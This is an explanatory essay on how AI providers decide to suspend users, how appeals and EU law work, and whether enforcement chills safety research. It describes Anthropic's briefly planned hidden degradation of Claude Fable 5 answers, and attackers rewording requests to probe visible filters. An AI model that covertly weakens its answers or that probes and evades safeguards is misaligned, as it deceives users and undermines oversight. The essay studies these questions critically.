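A provider can rarely be certain what a user intends, so it has to decide how much doubt to accept before it closes an account. That depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let W be the cost of wrongly sanctioning an innocent user, M the cost of wrongly leaving an abuser alone, and p the probability that the user is an abuser. The expected cost of a sanction is then (1 − p)W, and the expected cost of doing nothing is pM. A sanction is the better choice when

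pM > (1 − p)W, and therefore when

p > W/(W + M).

If missing an abuser is nine times as bad as sanctioning an innocent user, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If missing an abuser is a quarter as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 percent.

A request for help with a weapon calls for a fairly low threshold for suspension, because people may die if the provider waits and is wrong, whereas a user it wrongly suspends can get the account back. An argument about a refusal calls for a fairly high one. If the provider leaves Hanna, the computing teacher, alone, the worst result is probably that she gets an explanation of a worm that textbooks already contain, but if it bans her, she could lose months of stored work. Waiting also gives the provider better evidence if Piet, who wants to build a worm, goes on to ask for code.

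The same evidence can therefore justify a ban in one case and not in another. In the earlier invented example, where 1 account in 10,000 was abusive, a flagged account had about a 9 percent chance of being abusive, and one still under suspicion after a second review had a 63 percent chance. The first figure is just below the 10 percent threshold, and the second is well above it but still below 80 percent.

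### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a ban prevents all the harm, but Piet could open another account or switch to an open-weight model. If a ban prevented only half the harm, the 10 percent threshold would rise to about 18 percent.

It also treats each decision as the provider's first dealing with the user. A confirmed earlier violation makes abuse more likely now and suggests that the user will try again, so both p and M go up. An unconfirmed flag deserves much less weight. If a classifier misread Hanna's question on Monday, it will probably misread the same question on Tuesday, so the second flag adds little evidence.

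Deterrence is missing too. A reputation for closing accounts may discourage people like Piet from trying, but it may also discourage researchers, and nobody has good figures for either effect.

The rule's most serious omission is fairness to the person banned. At a threshold of 10 percent, a provider may ban a group in which nine people out of ten are innocent, and the rule allows this because the total harm is lower. If M is a thousand times W, as it might be for a biological weapon, the threshold falls to about 0.1 percent, and the provider could ban almost anyone its detector flags. Innocent users would lose their accounts to protect everyone else. The provider also chooses the values of W and M. Because the user bears most of W, while the provider bears part of M through bad publicity and pressure from governments, the provider has a reason to set the threshold too low.

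### Measures short of a ban

Much of this difficulty comes from treating a ban as the only alternative to doing nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user and prevents 9 units of harm from an abusive one. A ban is then worthwhile once the probability of abuse exceeds 10 percent. If a filter can prevent 8 of those 9 units while doing only 0.02 units of harm to an innocent user, it is worthwhile once the probability exceeds about 0.25 percent. With the filter in place, a ban prevents only 1 more unit of harm from an abusive user and does 0.98 units more to an innocent one, so the threshold for a ban rises to about 49 percent. The better a provider's filters work, the stronger the evidence it needs before a ban is worth adding.

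| Measure | Works best against | Cost to an innocent user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one output | A single dangerous answer | One missing answer | The user can try again |
| Sending the request to a weaker model | Misuse that needs the strongest model | A worse answer | The weaker model may still help an abuser |
| Throttling | Harm that grows with volume | Delay | One dangerous answer can still get through |
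| Asking for verification | Abusers who can't pass the check | Time, privacy, and exclusion if ineligible | False or stolen identities |
| Warning with time to change | Careless or mistaken users | Worry, and a mark on the record | A determined abuser stays active |

Blocking is the mildest measure, and it can be quite precise. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of its Opus 5 and 5.5 models, such as a request to repeat it word for word. But Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that a question like "why did you do that?" is unaffected. It also says that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A block may therefore result from text the user never typed, which is a good reason not to count blocks towards a ban without checking what caused them.

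A weaker model can often give an innocent user most of what they need. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the Fable models currently pass many biology requests to Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. How much the user loses depends on the task. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 solved 95 percent of one set of programming problems and Opus 4.8 solved 88.6 percent. On the hardest part of another test, Fable 5 scored 29.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent.

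OpenAI used a similar measure for cybersecurity in spring 2026. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI sent suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2 and displayed a notice. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could reroute all its requests until the user passed verification or the restriction expired. Rerouting a whole account is much harder on an innocent user than rerouting one request, since most of the affected work may have nothing to do with hacking.

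Throttling suits distillation because a distiller who gets a hundredth of the answers has far less to train on, while Joel, the doctoral student, could still finish his study a few weeks late. But a limit on each account won't do much against a campaign that spreads its requests over thousands of accounts unless the provider first links those accounts. Throttling also doesn't stop a user who needs only one answer.

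Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests. It normally doesn't charge for a request blocked before the model produces any output, but it does when the filters for biology, distillation or the development of advanced language models block it. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false-positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. The charge works like a small fine for each attempt. Hanna would barely notice it, but it could add up for Joel, whose research consists of requests that a filter might block.

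Verification is the only one of these measures that directly gives the provider new evidence. OpenAI launched its verification scheme for cybersecurity work in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and now runs it under the name Daybreak. It considers applicants' identity, their intended use and the risks, and does not approve everyone. Individuals must be at least 18, so a sixteen-year-old who finds flaws in software would fail the check for a reason unrelated to abuse. Failing it should therefore not count as evidence of guilt.

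A warning with time to change is best for people who didn't know the rule or didn't think it applied to them. OpenAI tells users who receive one to adjust their behaviour and follow any deadline in the notice. This is sensible for a student whose script is doing more than they intended, but it would give someone planning an attack time to finish.

Any of these measures does less damage if it expires automatically. Anthropic says it removes the stricter filters it applies to repeat violators after a period with few or no violations, but OpenAI cannot currently unblock an end user whose identifier it has blocked. An irreversible mistake has a higher W, so the threshold rule requires stronger evidence for such a block, even though it is formally milder than closing an account.

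### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

All of the measures above let users know that something has happened. In June 2026 Anthropic tried one that did not.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with visible filters for hacking, biology and distillation. It used a different method for requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as how to build training infrastructure or design specialised chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the original wording of the system card, the technical document released with the model. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not switch to another model. Instead, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or making small changes to the model itself.

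Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical restriction would also work on those most willing to break the terms. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

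Though small overall, the restriction might have had a noticeable effect on those organisations. If they produced 0.1 percent of all traffic, it would have affected about 30 percent of their requests. That share would be smaller if they were heavier users than average, as they may well have been.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes Interconnects, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Understanding AI reports that critics feared the restriction would prevent academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, though they could be frustrating. He objected to a model becoming less intelligent without his knowledge, and asked in Interconnects why Anthropic had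 not simply used a classifier to downgrade these requests as well.

Anthropic did almost exactly that on the evening of 10 June, when it announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would receive a reason for any refusal. It told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. It revised the system card on 11 June.

Anthropic disclosed the original restriction on Fable 5 on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, and the restriction did not reroute requests. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that researchers had found the model quietly rerouting requests and that its documentation had not disclosed this. The dispute began because people read the system card. There is no good evidence that anyone had detected the restriction by using the model, so without the disclosure,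 researchers might not have found out.

After the apology, Lambert credited Anthropic with changing quickly but wrote that the change did not fully restore trust. Simon Willison, the developer who had objected to OpenAI's hidden reasoning in 2024, would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic has kept it, applied the visible version to later Fable models, and added similar filters to Opus 5.5.

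### Why a hidden restriction can damage research more than a ban

A ban halfway through an experiment at least leaves Joel's existing results accurate, whereas a hidden restriction can distort them without his knowing.

Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 programming tasks, 200 of which involve training language models, and the unrestricted model would solve 80 percent of each kind. If a hidden restriction halves its success on those 200, he will find that it solves 72 percent overall and is half as good at training work as at everything else. He might reasonably describe this as a weakness of the model. Another researcher who repeated the test would probably hit the same restriction and confirm his mistake.

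Visible restrictions leave evidence that researchers can use. In Anthropic's test of command-line tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, and the same model without the extra safeguards scored 88 percent. Anthropic could report that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts had switched to Opus 4.8, which helps explain the difference. An outside researcher who is notified of every switch can also count the affected attempts and exclude them or analyse them separately.

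A hidden restriction can also produce behaviour that looks like a flaw in the model. According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the restriction caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic does not say that the released version did so, but anyone studying reasoning failures would want to know whether the provider had caused some of them.

A hidden restriction also harms people whose requests it never changes. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, argues that users would suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd, and concludes that a visible restriction affecting ten times as many requests would do less harm. The reviewer had no data on how widespread this suspicion was, but the argument holds without it. If Joel can't rule out a hidden change, he has to attach that doubt to every result he publishes,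 including the correct ones.

### The case for secrecy

Telling users that a request was blocked helps attackers as well as researchers. An attacker who sees that the filter caught a request can keep changing the wording until the notices stop. Anthropic gave this as its reason for the original design, in a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower, with "very few false positives".

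Attackers learn from the notices, so a provider may have to widen its visible filter to compensate, which will catch more innocent users. The LessWrong review adds that Anthropic's main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans are almost useless. Closing accounts prevents little harm if a laboratory can replace every one the next day, so it is understandable that Anthropic looked for another measure.

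The argument for withholding notice is weaker for Fable 5 than it first appears. Anthropic was already using visible filters against hacking and biological weapons, where attackers also have strong reasons to probe and a failure could be far worse. If notice was acceptable in those cases, Anthropic needed a special reason to withhold it from people asking about training language models. It said it wanted to release the model quickly, before it had built a robust visible filter. It could have delayed the release, or temporarily accepted more false positives as it did after the reversal.

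A provider can limit probing without deceiving anyone. It can charge for blocked requests, and it can keep the details of its classifier secret while still telling users when it has changed an answer. For the most dangerous requests, it could delay that notice by a few days. An attacker would then get no immediate feedback, but Joel would still get the notice before he published. No one has reported a provider doing this, and a patient attacker could still learn from a late notice.

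The question is not settled in practice. Three months after Anthropic apologised, the US security agencies advised secretly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Anthropic now promises on its help pages that all its switches to a weaker model are visible. That promise does not cover some other ways of changing an answer, such as the steering instructions that Anthropic described in 2025.

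### What this means for Hanna, Joel and Piet

Hanna should not lose her account, or even receive a warning, for arguing about a textbook question. The possible harm is small, so the threshold for a sanction is high, and her messages fall far below it. If the provider is still unsure, it can block that answer or have a weaker model give it. She loses little either way, and can still argue that the refusal was wrong.

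The provider should treat Piet the same as Hanna as long as his messages are the same as hers, because it has no evidence to tell them apart. Once he asks for working malicious code, both the probability of abuse and the likely harm go up. The provider should first block the code. If he keeps trying to get it, suspending the account during a review is reasonable, since one success may be all he needs, and a confirmed attempt would justify a ban. If he asked for help with a biological weapon instead, the provider should suspend him at once and correct any mistake afterwards.

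Joel's case depends on what the provider means by abuse. If abuse includes every unauthorised bypass of a safeguard, then p, the probability of abuse, is close to 1 as soon as he gets past one. The rule then favours a sanction however harmless his questions are, because it counts no harm from a correct sanction. But stopping Joel would deprive the public of his findings even if he had broken the terms, so p should be the probability that he will do harm, and his lack of permission should not decide the matter.

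On that reading, the provider should start by throttling Joel's script and asking what it is for. It can also ask for his research plan and compare it with his requests, which would take him an email and perhaps a few days. If he doesn't reply, it can suspend the API key that the script uses and leave the rest of the university's account alone. If his study moves on to requests whose answers would be dangerous in anyone's hands, the provider has good reason to block those answers even if it believes everything he says, because he could still leak them or have them stolen. Whatever the provider does, it should tell him when the measure began and which requests were affected, so that he can remove them from his results.

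## What notice, reasons and appeal does a sanctioned user get?

Joel, the doctoral student, can remove affected requests from his results only if the provider tells him which they were. He needs much the same information to defend himself against a ban. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let banned users appeal, but none promises in its instructions to identify the conversation that led to the ban.

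### From the notice to the decision

Suppose Joel and Hanna, the teacher who argued about a computer worm, both lose their accounts. If the provider is OpenAI, they should look for an email. OpenAI tells users that the notice of a closure contains the reason and the next steps, but its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify you with details and reasons". The reason can also be very short. The security researcher log4j, whose account OpenAI closed by mistake in October 2026, reported getting the phrase "Cyber Abuse".

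Anthropic lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaching its terms of service. It does not promise to tell the user which one applies. Hanna would need to know, because proof of her address might help her contest a ban based on location but not one for repeated policy violations.

Google promises to notify users in the product or by email once it has confirmed a violation of its generative AI policy. If it disables someone's whole Google account, the user gets an explanation when they try to sign in, according to Google's *Your account is disabled*. Some developers report being told much less. In a forum post titled *Appeal*, a user quoted an error message that gave "violation of Terms of Service" as the only reason for losing access to Gemini. The user concluded from other people's posts that a third-party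 tool was probably to blame, and apologised to Google for using it without knowing whether that was the reason. Another developer, in *Request for Manual Review*, reported finding no reason, no notice and no way to appeal for several blocked projects. Both reports give only the user's side, and Google may have had good grounds for both decisions.

Starting an appeal is simple. At Anthropic, a banned user logs in to the banned account and fills out a form, while a user who has only been warned sends an email. If Anthropic has paused an organisation, a member in good standing can click a button to request a review. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its notice and has a separate form for people who can't get into their email. The form asks for the user's and organisation's ID numbers, relevant information about the account's activity, and why the user believes the decision was a mistake.

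That last question is difficult to answer without knowing what the decision was based on. Joel could send his research plan, but if OpenAI suspected distillation, it would mainly want to know what he had done with the answers. Google reviews at most two appeals for some violations, so a user who guesses wrong in the first has only one left.

Anthropic's Safeguards team, which designs and runs its detection systems, also reviews appeals. Anthropic doesn't say whether the reviewer must have had no part in the original ban. In a report for 2024, OpenAI said that an automated system tracked each account's violations and sent warnings, people typically reviewed violations that could lead to termination, and a human agent considered any appeal. Google says one of its reviewers re-evaluates a second appeal but doesn't say who or what handles the first.

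None of the three companies sets a deadline for its decision in these instructions. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and more email. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page promised a response "as promptly as possible", but the current version gives no timeframe. One Gemini developer, in *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*, reported hearing nothing for more than 14 days after Google had promised an answer in two business days. Google appears to handle advertisers' appeals faster. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page on a campaign site about account bans, quotes a November 2025 announcement in which Google said that it resolved 99 percent of appeals over suspended advertising accounts within 24 hours. The comparison is imperfect because advertisers are paying customers and their cases may be easier to check.

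In the meantime, Google and Anthropic may let a banned user download stored data. Google does not allow this in cases such as a hijacked account, a valid legal request or egregious content. If an appeal to Google fails and the user takes no further action, Google permanently disables the account and considers deleting it. OpenAI does not mention data export in its appeal instructions. It does refer temporarily suspended users to customer support for refunds and cancellations, but none of the three companies promises in its instructions to refund a banned user.

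### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic has published its numbers of bans, appeals and reversals for four half-years, in a February 2025 report and later versions from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
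| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic restored 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026. At the previous period's reversal rate, it would have restored about 13,000.

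Anthropic has not explained the increase. It may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The mix of bans may also have changed. For example, a sudden campaign against accounts from unsupported regions could lead to bans on travellers who can easily prove where they live. The totals don't show whether users are being treated better or worse.

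People who appeal are not a random sample of banned users, so the 10.6 percent reversal rate can't be applied to all 11.4 million bans. An innocent subscriber has a strong reason to appeal, while a spammer with a thousand disposable accounts has little reason to appeal for any of them. The reversals amount to 0.37 percent of all bans, or about 1 in 270. If Anthropic reversed bans only because they were wrong, and not to give some users a second chance, the error rate for all bans is at least roughly that high.

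The estimated rate of wrongful bans depends on how many wrongly banned users appeal. If one in five appeals and all of them win, the 42,000 reversals would imply 210,000 wrongful bans, or 1.8 percent of all bans. If only one in twenty appeals, they would imply 840,000, or 7.4 percent. Both estimates would double if reviewers rejected half of the valid appeals. Anthropic could narrow this range by having people carefully review a random sample of bans, including ones nobody appealed, and publishing the result.

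Timing also affects the figures, because Anthropic reports how many appeals users filed but not how many it decided. Some appeals from June 2026 were probably still undecided when it published the figures in July, and some reversals may be of appeals filed in 2025. Users filed an average of about 2,200 appeals a day, so even a short backlog would contain tens of thousands of cases.

The four periods may not be fully comparable either. Anthropic's first two reports described enforcement only of its usage policy. In January 2026 it added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions to the description. It may already have been counting bans under those rules, but if not, part of the later increase comes from counting more kinds of ban.

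For Joel, the largest gap is that Anthropic does not break the totals down by rule. Bans for fraud, for living in an unsupported country and for attempted jailbreaks all go into the same number, and researchers are not counted separately. If Anthropic had wrongly banned 500 researchers and then restored all of them, they would account for little more than 1 percent of the reversals, and nobody could tell from the table that it had happened.

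### Figures from other companies

OpenAI publishes no comparable table. Its *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government requests and reports of child exploitation, but not for bans or appeals. The company does release data on enforcement in the European Union, where the law requires it. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, it records warnings as suspensions of service and counts each action separately when it takes several over the same content. Adding up the suspensions will therefore overstate how many people lost access.

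Social media companies report much higher reversal rates. The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal complaints. In *DSA appeals*, Maynard calculated a rate of 39.1 percent for the second half of 2025, using data from the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of that data, which excludes Google Search because it reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

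Anthropic's 10.6 percent looks low next to these figures, which could mean either that its bans are more accurate or that its reviewers are harder to persuade. Most importantly, the figures aren't directly comparable, because the platforms' include decisions about individual posts. A reviewer can check a removed post against a rule in a minute, but Joel's reviewer would have to make sense of several thousand messages.

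### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates companies that carry, store or publish material for their users. It gives sanctioned users a right to reasons and, in some cases, to two kinds of appeal. A company's duties depend on the type of service it provides, and *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) explains which duties apply to which companies. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request, and an online platform is a hosting service that also makes that information public.

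| What the user gets | Who has to provide it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of reasons | All hosting services | Due by the time the restriction begins |
| An internal complaint | Online platforms, except small firms | Free, open for six months, with human oversight of the decision |
| Outside dispute settlement | Online platforms, except small firms | An independent body reviews the case, but its decision is not binding |
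| A court case | Any provider | Depends on national law |

The statement of reasons would answer most of Joel's questions. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the relevant article, which requires the provider to state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and why the user's material broke that rule. The provider must also disclose any use of automation in the decision and explain how the user can challenge it. The only general exceptions are for official orders, users whose contact details the provider lacks, and "deceptive high-volume commercial content", mainly spam.

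The duty covers more than bans, since it applies when a provider suspends a service "in whole or in part", and Husovec counts slowing a service down as a restriction of this kind. Throttling Joel's account would therefore require a statement of reasons, and presumably withdrawing his access to one model would too. The US security agencies' advice to secretly give suspected distillers worse answers could be hard to reconcile with this duty in Europe, if the duty applies to chatbots at all.

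An automated system cannot decide an internal complaint alone, and the people overseeing it must be suitably qualified. The provider must also be able to undo its original decision. Husovec infers that the provider may at first only disable the disputed material, and must keep it until the six-month complaint period ends. This would protect Hanna's stored conversations as well as her access.

When platforms suspend people for misuse such as repeatedly providing illegal content, the Act also requires them to consider how serious the misuse was and, where they can identify it, the user's intention, according to the text in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*. The Act doesn't set out how to recognise good faith, but it does prevent platforms from ignoring clear evidence of it in such cases.

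Settling disputes through an outside body has worked badly for account suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of suspension cases from April 2025 to March 2026, platforms were "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needed for an independent review. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* reports that platforms, settlement bodies, regulators and the Commission are discussing common standards to solve this. Joel would be better placed than most users because he keeps his own logs, but they wouldn't show what the provider had inferred from them.

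### Which AI services the Act covers

As of late 2026, it is uncertain how much of this applies to private conversations with a chatbot. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules.

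Those rules won't give Hanna an appeal. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list duties to assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits, and give researchers access to data. These duties may eventually produce better figures on wrongful bans, but they do not oblige OpenAI to reconsider any particular ban. The designation is also based on ChatGPT's search function, which had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

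Hanna's rights therefore depend on whether ChatGPT also counts as a hosting service or an online platform. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it is a hosting service because users supply their prompts and implicitly ask OpenAI to store them, for instance so they can continue a conversation later. They cite an opposing view from Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who point out that the model, not the user, writes the text people come for. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model writes the answers but reply that the prompts still come from the user. If they are right, a user whose account OpenAI closes over their prompts is entitled to a statement of reasons.

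A user gets the two kinds of appeal only if ChatGPT also counts as an online platform. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that it does for public custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up and publish for others. They say it does not yet count as one for ordinary prompts, because nobody else can see them, or for conversations shared by link, because the public can't search for them. On this reading, Hanna's right to complain could depend on whether she had once published a custom GPT, regardless of how much she lost or whether she deserved to lose it.

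The companies seem to take a somewhat wider view in their own reports. OpenAI's letter on 2025 covers ChatGPT, search, custom GPTs, the video tool Sora and the company's developer forum. In it, OpenAI says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the Act's complaint procedure, but does not specify which. The list does not include the API, so the letter offers little to Joel, who runs his script there.

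Anthropic published its first report under the Act in February 2026, covering May to December 2025. Its overview says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act, but doesn't list them. Anthropic describes using classifiers and user reports, having its outside search provider block links to illegal or prohibited content, and taking action against accounts. It published the counts separately in the EU's standard template, whose format it said did not always suit a service like Claude.ai. The report excludes moderation in the parts of Claude.ai that Anthropic considers outside the Act, so it can't be used to check the worldwide totals for bans.

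### The Santa Clara Principles

A user outside Europe can still measure a provider against the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard that a coalition of advocates and academics issued in 2018. Under the principles, companies should publish how many posts they remove and how many accounts they suspend, tell each affected user the reason, and let the user appeal to a person who was "not involved in the initial decision" (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018). The coalition says the notice should give enough detail about the policy the user violated.

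Anthropic meets the basic demand to publish how many accounts it suspends, but OpenAI does not do so worldwide. OpenAI and Google say they give users reasons in at least some cases, but "Cyber Abuse" and "violation of Terms of Service" are hardly detailed enough. In its appeal instructions, Anthropic does not promise to give a reason. None of the three companies promises in its instructions that someone new will review the appeal, although this would be one of the easiest improvements to make. It would help because a reviewer who has already decided that Joel's script looks malicious is likely to think so again.

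The coalition wrote the principles for companies that publish users' posts, and later added more detailed expectations for the largest ones. Its toolkit for companies lists Google, Apple, Facebook and Reddit among the endorsers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. According to the toolkit, very few endorsers have fully met the demands. Endorsing the principles is therefore weak evidence that a company follows them, but the principles show that independent review and specific reasons were established expectations long before chatbots became popular.

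### Would naming the rule be enough?

Providers have reason to keep notices short, because a detailed notice can help users evade detection. Anthropic made a similar argument in defending the hidden restriction on Fable 5, when it said that people can probe a safeguard they can see. If a notice quoted the phrase that triggered a classifier, or gave the number of flags that led to the ban, Piet could use that information on his next account to get help building his worm.

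Naming only the rule would reveal much less. The rules are public, Piet knows that he asked for malicious code, and he already knows from the ban that the provider noticed.

Hanna might need only the name of the rule. If she has had a few dozen conversations about lesson plans and one about a computer worm, she can work out from a notice that mentions malware which conversation to explain. Knowing the rule would also help Joel choose his evidence. He could explain how he used the answers if the charge were distillation, or send his research plan if it were bypassing safeguards. But he would still have to guess which of several thousand messages the provider objected to.

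Broad rules make it harder for users to guess which of their actions prompted a warning. OpenAI's 2024 warnings to users of its o1 models named a suspected violation but not the conduct that had raised the suspicion, and recipients disagreed about what that conduct was.

A notice could also identify the conversation or, for an API customer, the project and the dates. An attacker could learn somewhat more from this. If Piet had tried a different approach in each of twenty conversations and the notice identified only one, he might infer that the other nineteen had gone undetected. The provider can make that inference less reliable by giving a range of dates and stating that the notice doesn't list every violation. The provider has a stronger case for naming only the rule when it closes a large network of linked accounts, because whoever runs the network could compare thousands of notices and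 work out what the detector missed.

Naming only the rule therefore largely meets the provider's concern but only partly meets the user's. It would also fall short of the Digital Services Act wherever the duty to give reasons applies, since the provider must state the facts behind its decision. The Act leaves some room for secrecy because it requires reasons only as precise "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". A provider could plausibly argue that this lets it withhold how its classifier works, but it would find it much harder to justify not saying which week of Joel's experiment led to the sanction.

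The number of bans does not justify vague notices. No company's staff could write 11.4 million individual explanations in six months, but Husovec points out that the Act allows automated systems to issue them. A system that closes an account over particular conversations could record the dates of those conversations and include them in the email.

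## Does enforcement discourage independent safety research?

A researcher who expects a vague notice and a slow appeal may decide that some experiments aren't worth the risk. This is called a chilling effect, where people avoid lawful and useful work, or don't publish it, because they fear a penalty.

Critics of the providers often treat four claims about a chilling effect as one: that providers have sanctioned researchers, that researchers fear sanctions, that this fear changes what they study or publish, and that the public knows less about AI's risks as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a provider can ban one researcher without deterring others, and a rule can deter researchers even if the provider never enforces it.

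### Sanctions on researchers

Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that they knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot maker Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney had suspended the most. The paper omits the details of most cases to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't check what the researchers did or what reasons the companies gave. Many of its authors test AI systems and were well placed to hear of suspensions, but they were also campaigning for protection for such research. The paper is good evidence that suspensions had happened by March 2024, but not of how many there were or whether they were justified.

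The one case they describe is that of Reid Southen, a film concept artist and one of the 23 authors. In December 2023, Southen noticed that the latest version of Midjourney could produce images very close to stills from well-known films, including *Joker*. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote the next day that Southen had done this with almost no effort and had quickly repeated it with several other films. Midjourney did not mark the images as based on copyrighted work. Before the day was over, it had revoked Southen's access and wiped his history.

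Longpre and colleagues report that Midjourney then suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or justification. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account. DailyAI's *Midjourney V6 criticized for being too good at copying* (2023) reports that the company also changed its terms so that anyone who used the service "to try to violate" intellectual property rights risked legal action or a permanent ban.

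Marcus called the ban retaliation. The timing supports him, but Midjourney may instead have thought Southen was infringing the film studios' copyright. It gave no reason, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. The new clause is also ambiguous. Longpre and colleagues saw it as a penalty for research into copyright. The wording DailyAI quotes doesn't mention research, but it could easily cover someone who asks for a film still to see whether the model will produce it.

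The ban did not suppress Southen's finding. Marcus and Southen published further tests of Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, a guest article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The news site Aftermath points out that when Disney and Universal later sued Midjourney, their filing was full of similar comparisons. But Southen had posted his images before he lost access. If Midjourney had wiped his history a few hours earlier, it might have destroyed the evidence.

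Midjourney also banned Tim Boucher, who had exposed a flaw in its safety filters that let users generate nude images. The Debrief reports that he was one of a growing number of users the company had removed for testing the limits of its moderation. A similar test by the Daily Dot, a news site, suggested that the flaw was still there.

Clear cases from 2025 and 2026 are harder to find. Log4j, whose account OpenAI closed by mistake in October 2026, was studying a television, not the model. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla was testing a model, but that was in 2024, and OpenAI only warned him. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, a developer at OpenAI who created the AI agent OpenClaw, over "suspicious" activity. According to AI News' *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw's creator from accessing Claude* (2026), he regained access a few hours later, after his post about the suspension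 went viral.

When a provider bans researchers, they may not be studying AI. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes life scientists whom Anthropic cut off in September 2026. They had concealed their location and the purpose of their work, but Anthropic did not know whether they meant harm. Most of the millions of accounts Anthropic bans presumably have no connection with research.

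These cases can't be used to estimate how often providers sanction safety researchers, because an audience helps to make a case public, as it did with log4j's ban. An audience probably also helps to get a ban reversed. The researchers whom Longpre and colleagues kept anonymous may be more typical, but nobody can count them.

### Fear of sanctions

Longpre and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that researchers are afraid. They summarised informal discussions among themselves and colleagues who evaluate AI systems. Researchers worried about losing an account they needed for other work. They also worried about whether to release their findings, methods or exploits, and whether to tell the company first.

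The paper acknowledges that its sample was skewed, because it included only people who had chosen to do safety research. Leaving out people who were too worried to start would make the discussions understate the fear. But people who help write a paper calling for protection are probably more worried than most of their colleagues, which would make the discussions overstate it.

More systematic interviews exist, but they were designed to answer other questions. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models to define the activity, explain why people did it and describe their strategies. They were motivated mostly by curiosity and fun, with some concern about harm, and someone who tests models for fun gives up little by stopping. The participants ranged from professors and security testers to someone who managed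 inventory at a cannabis farm, so a chilling effect could reach well beyond universities and professional laboratories.

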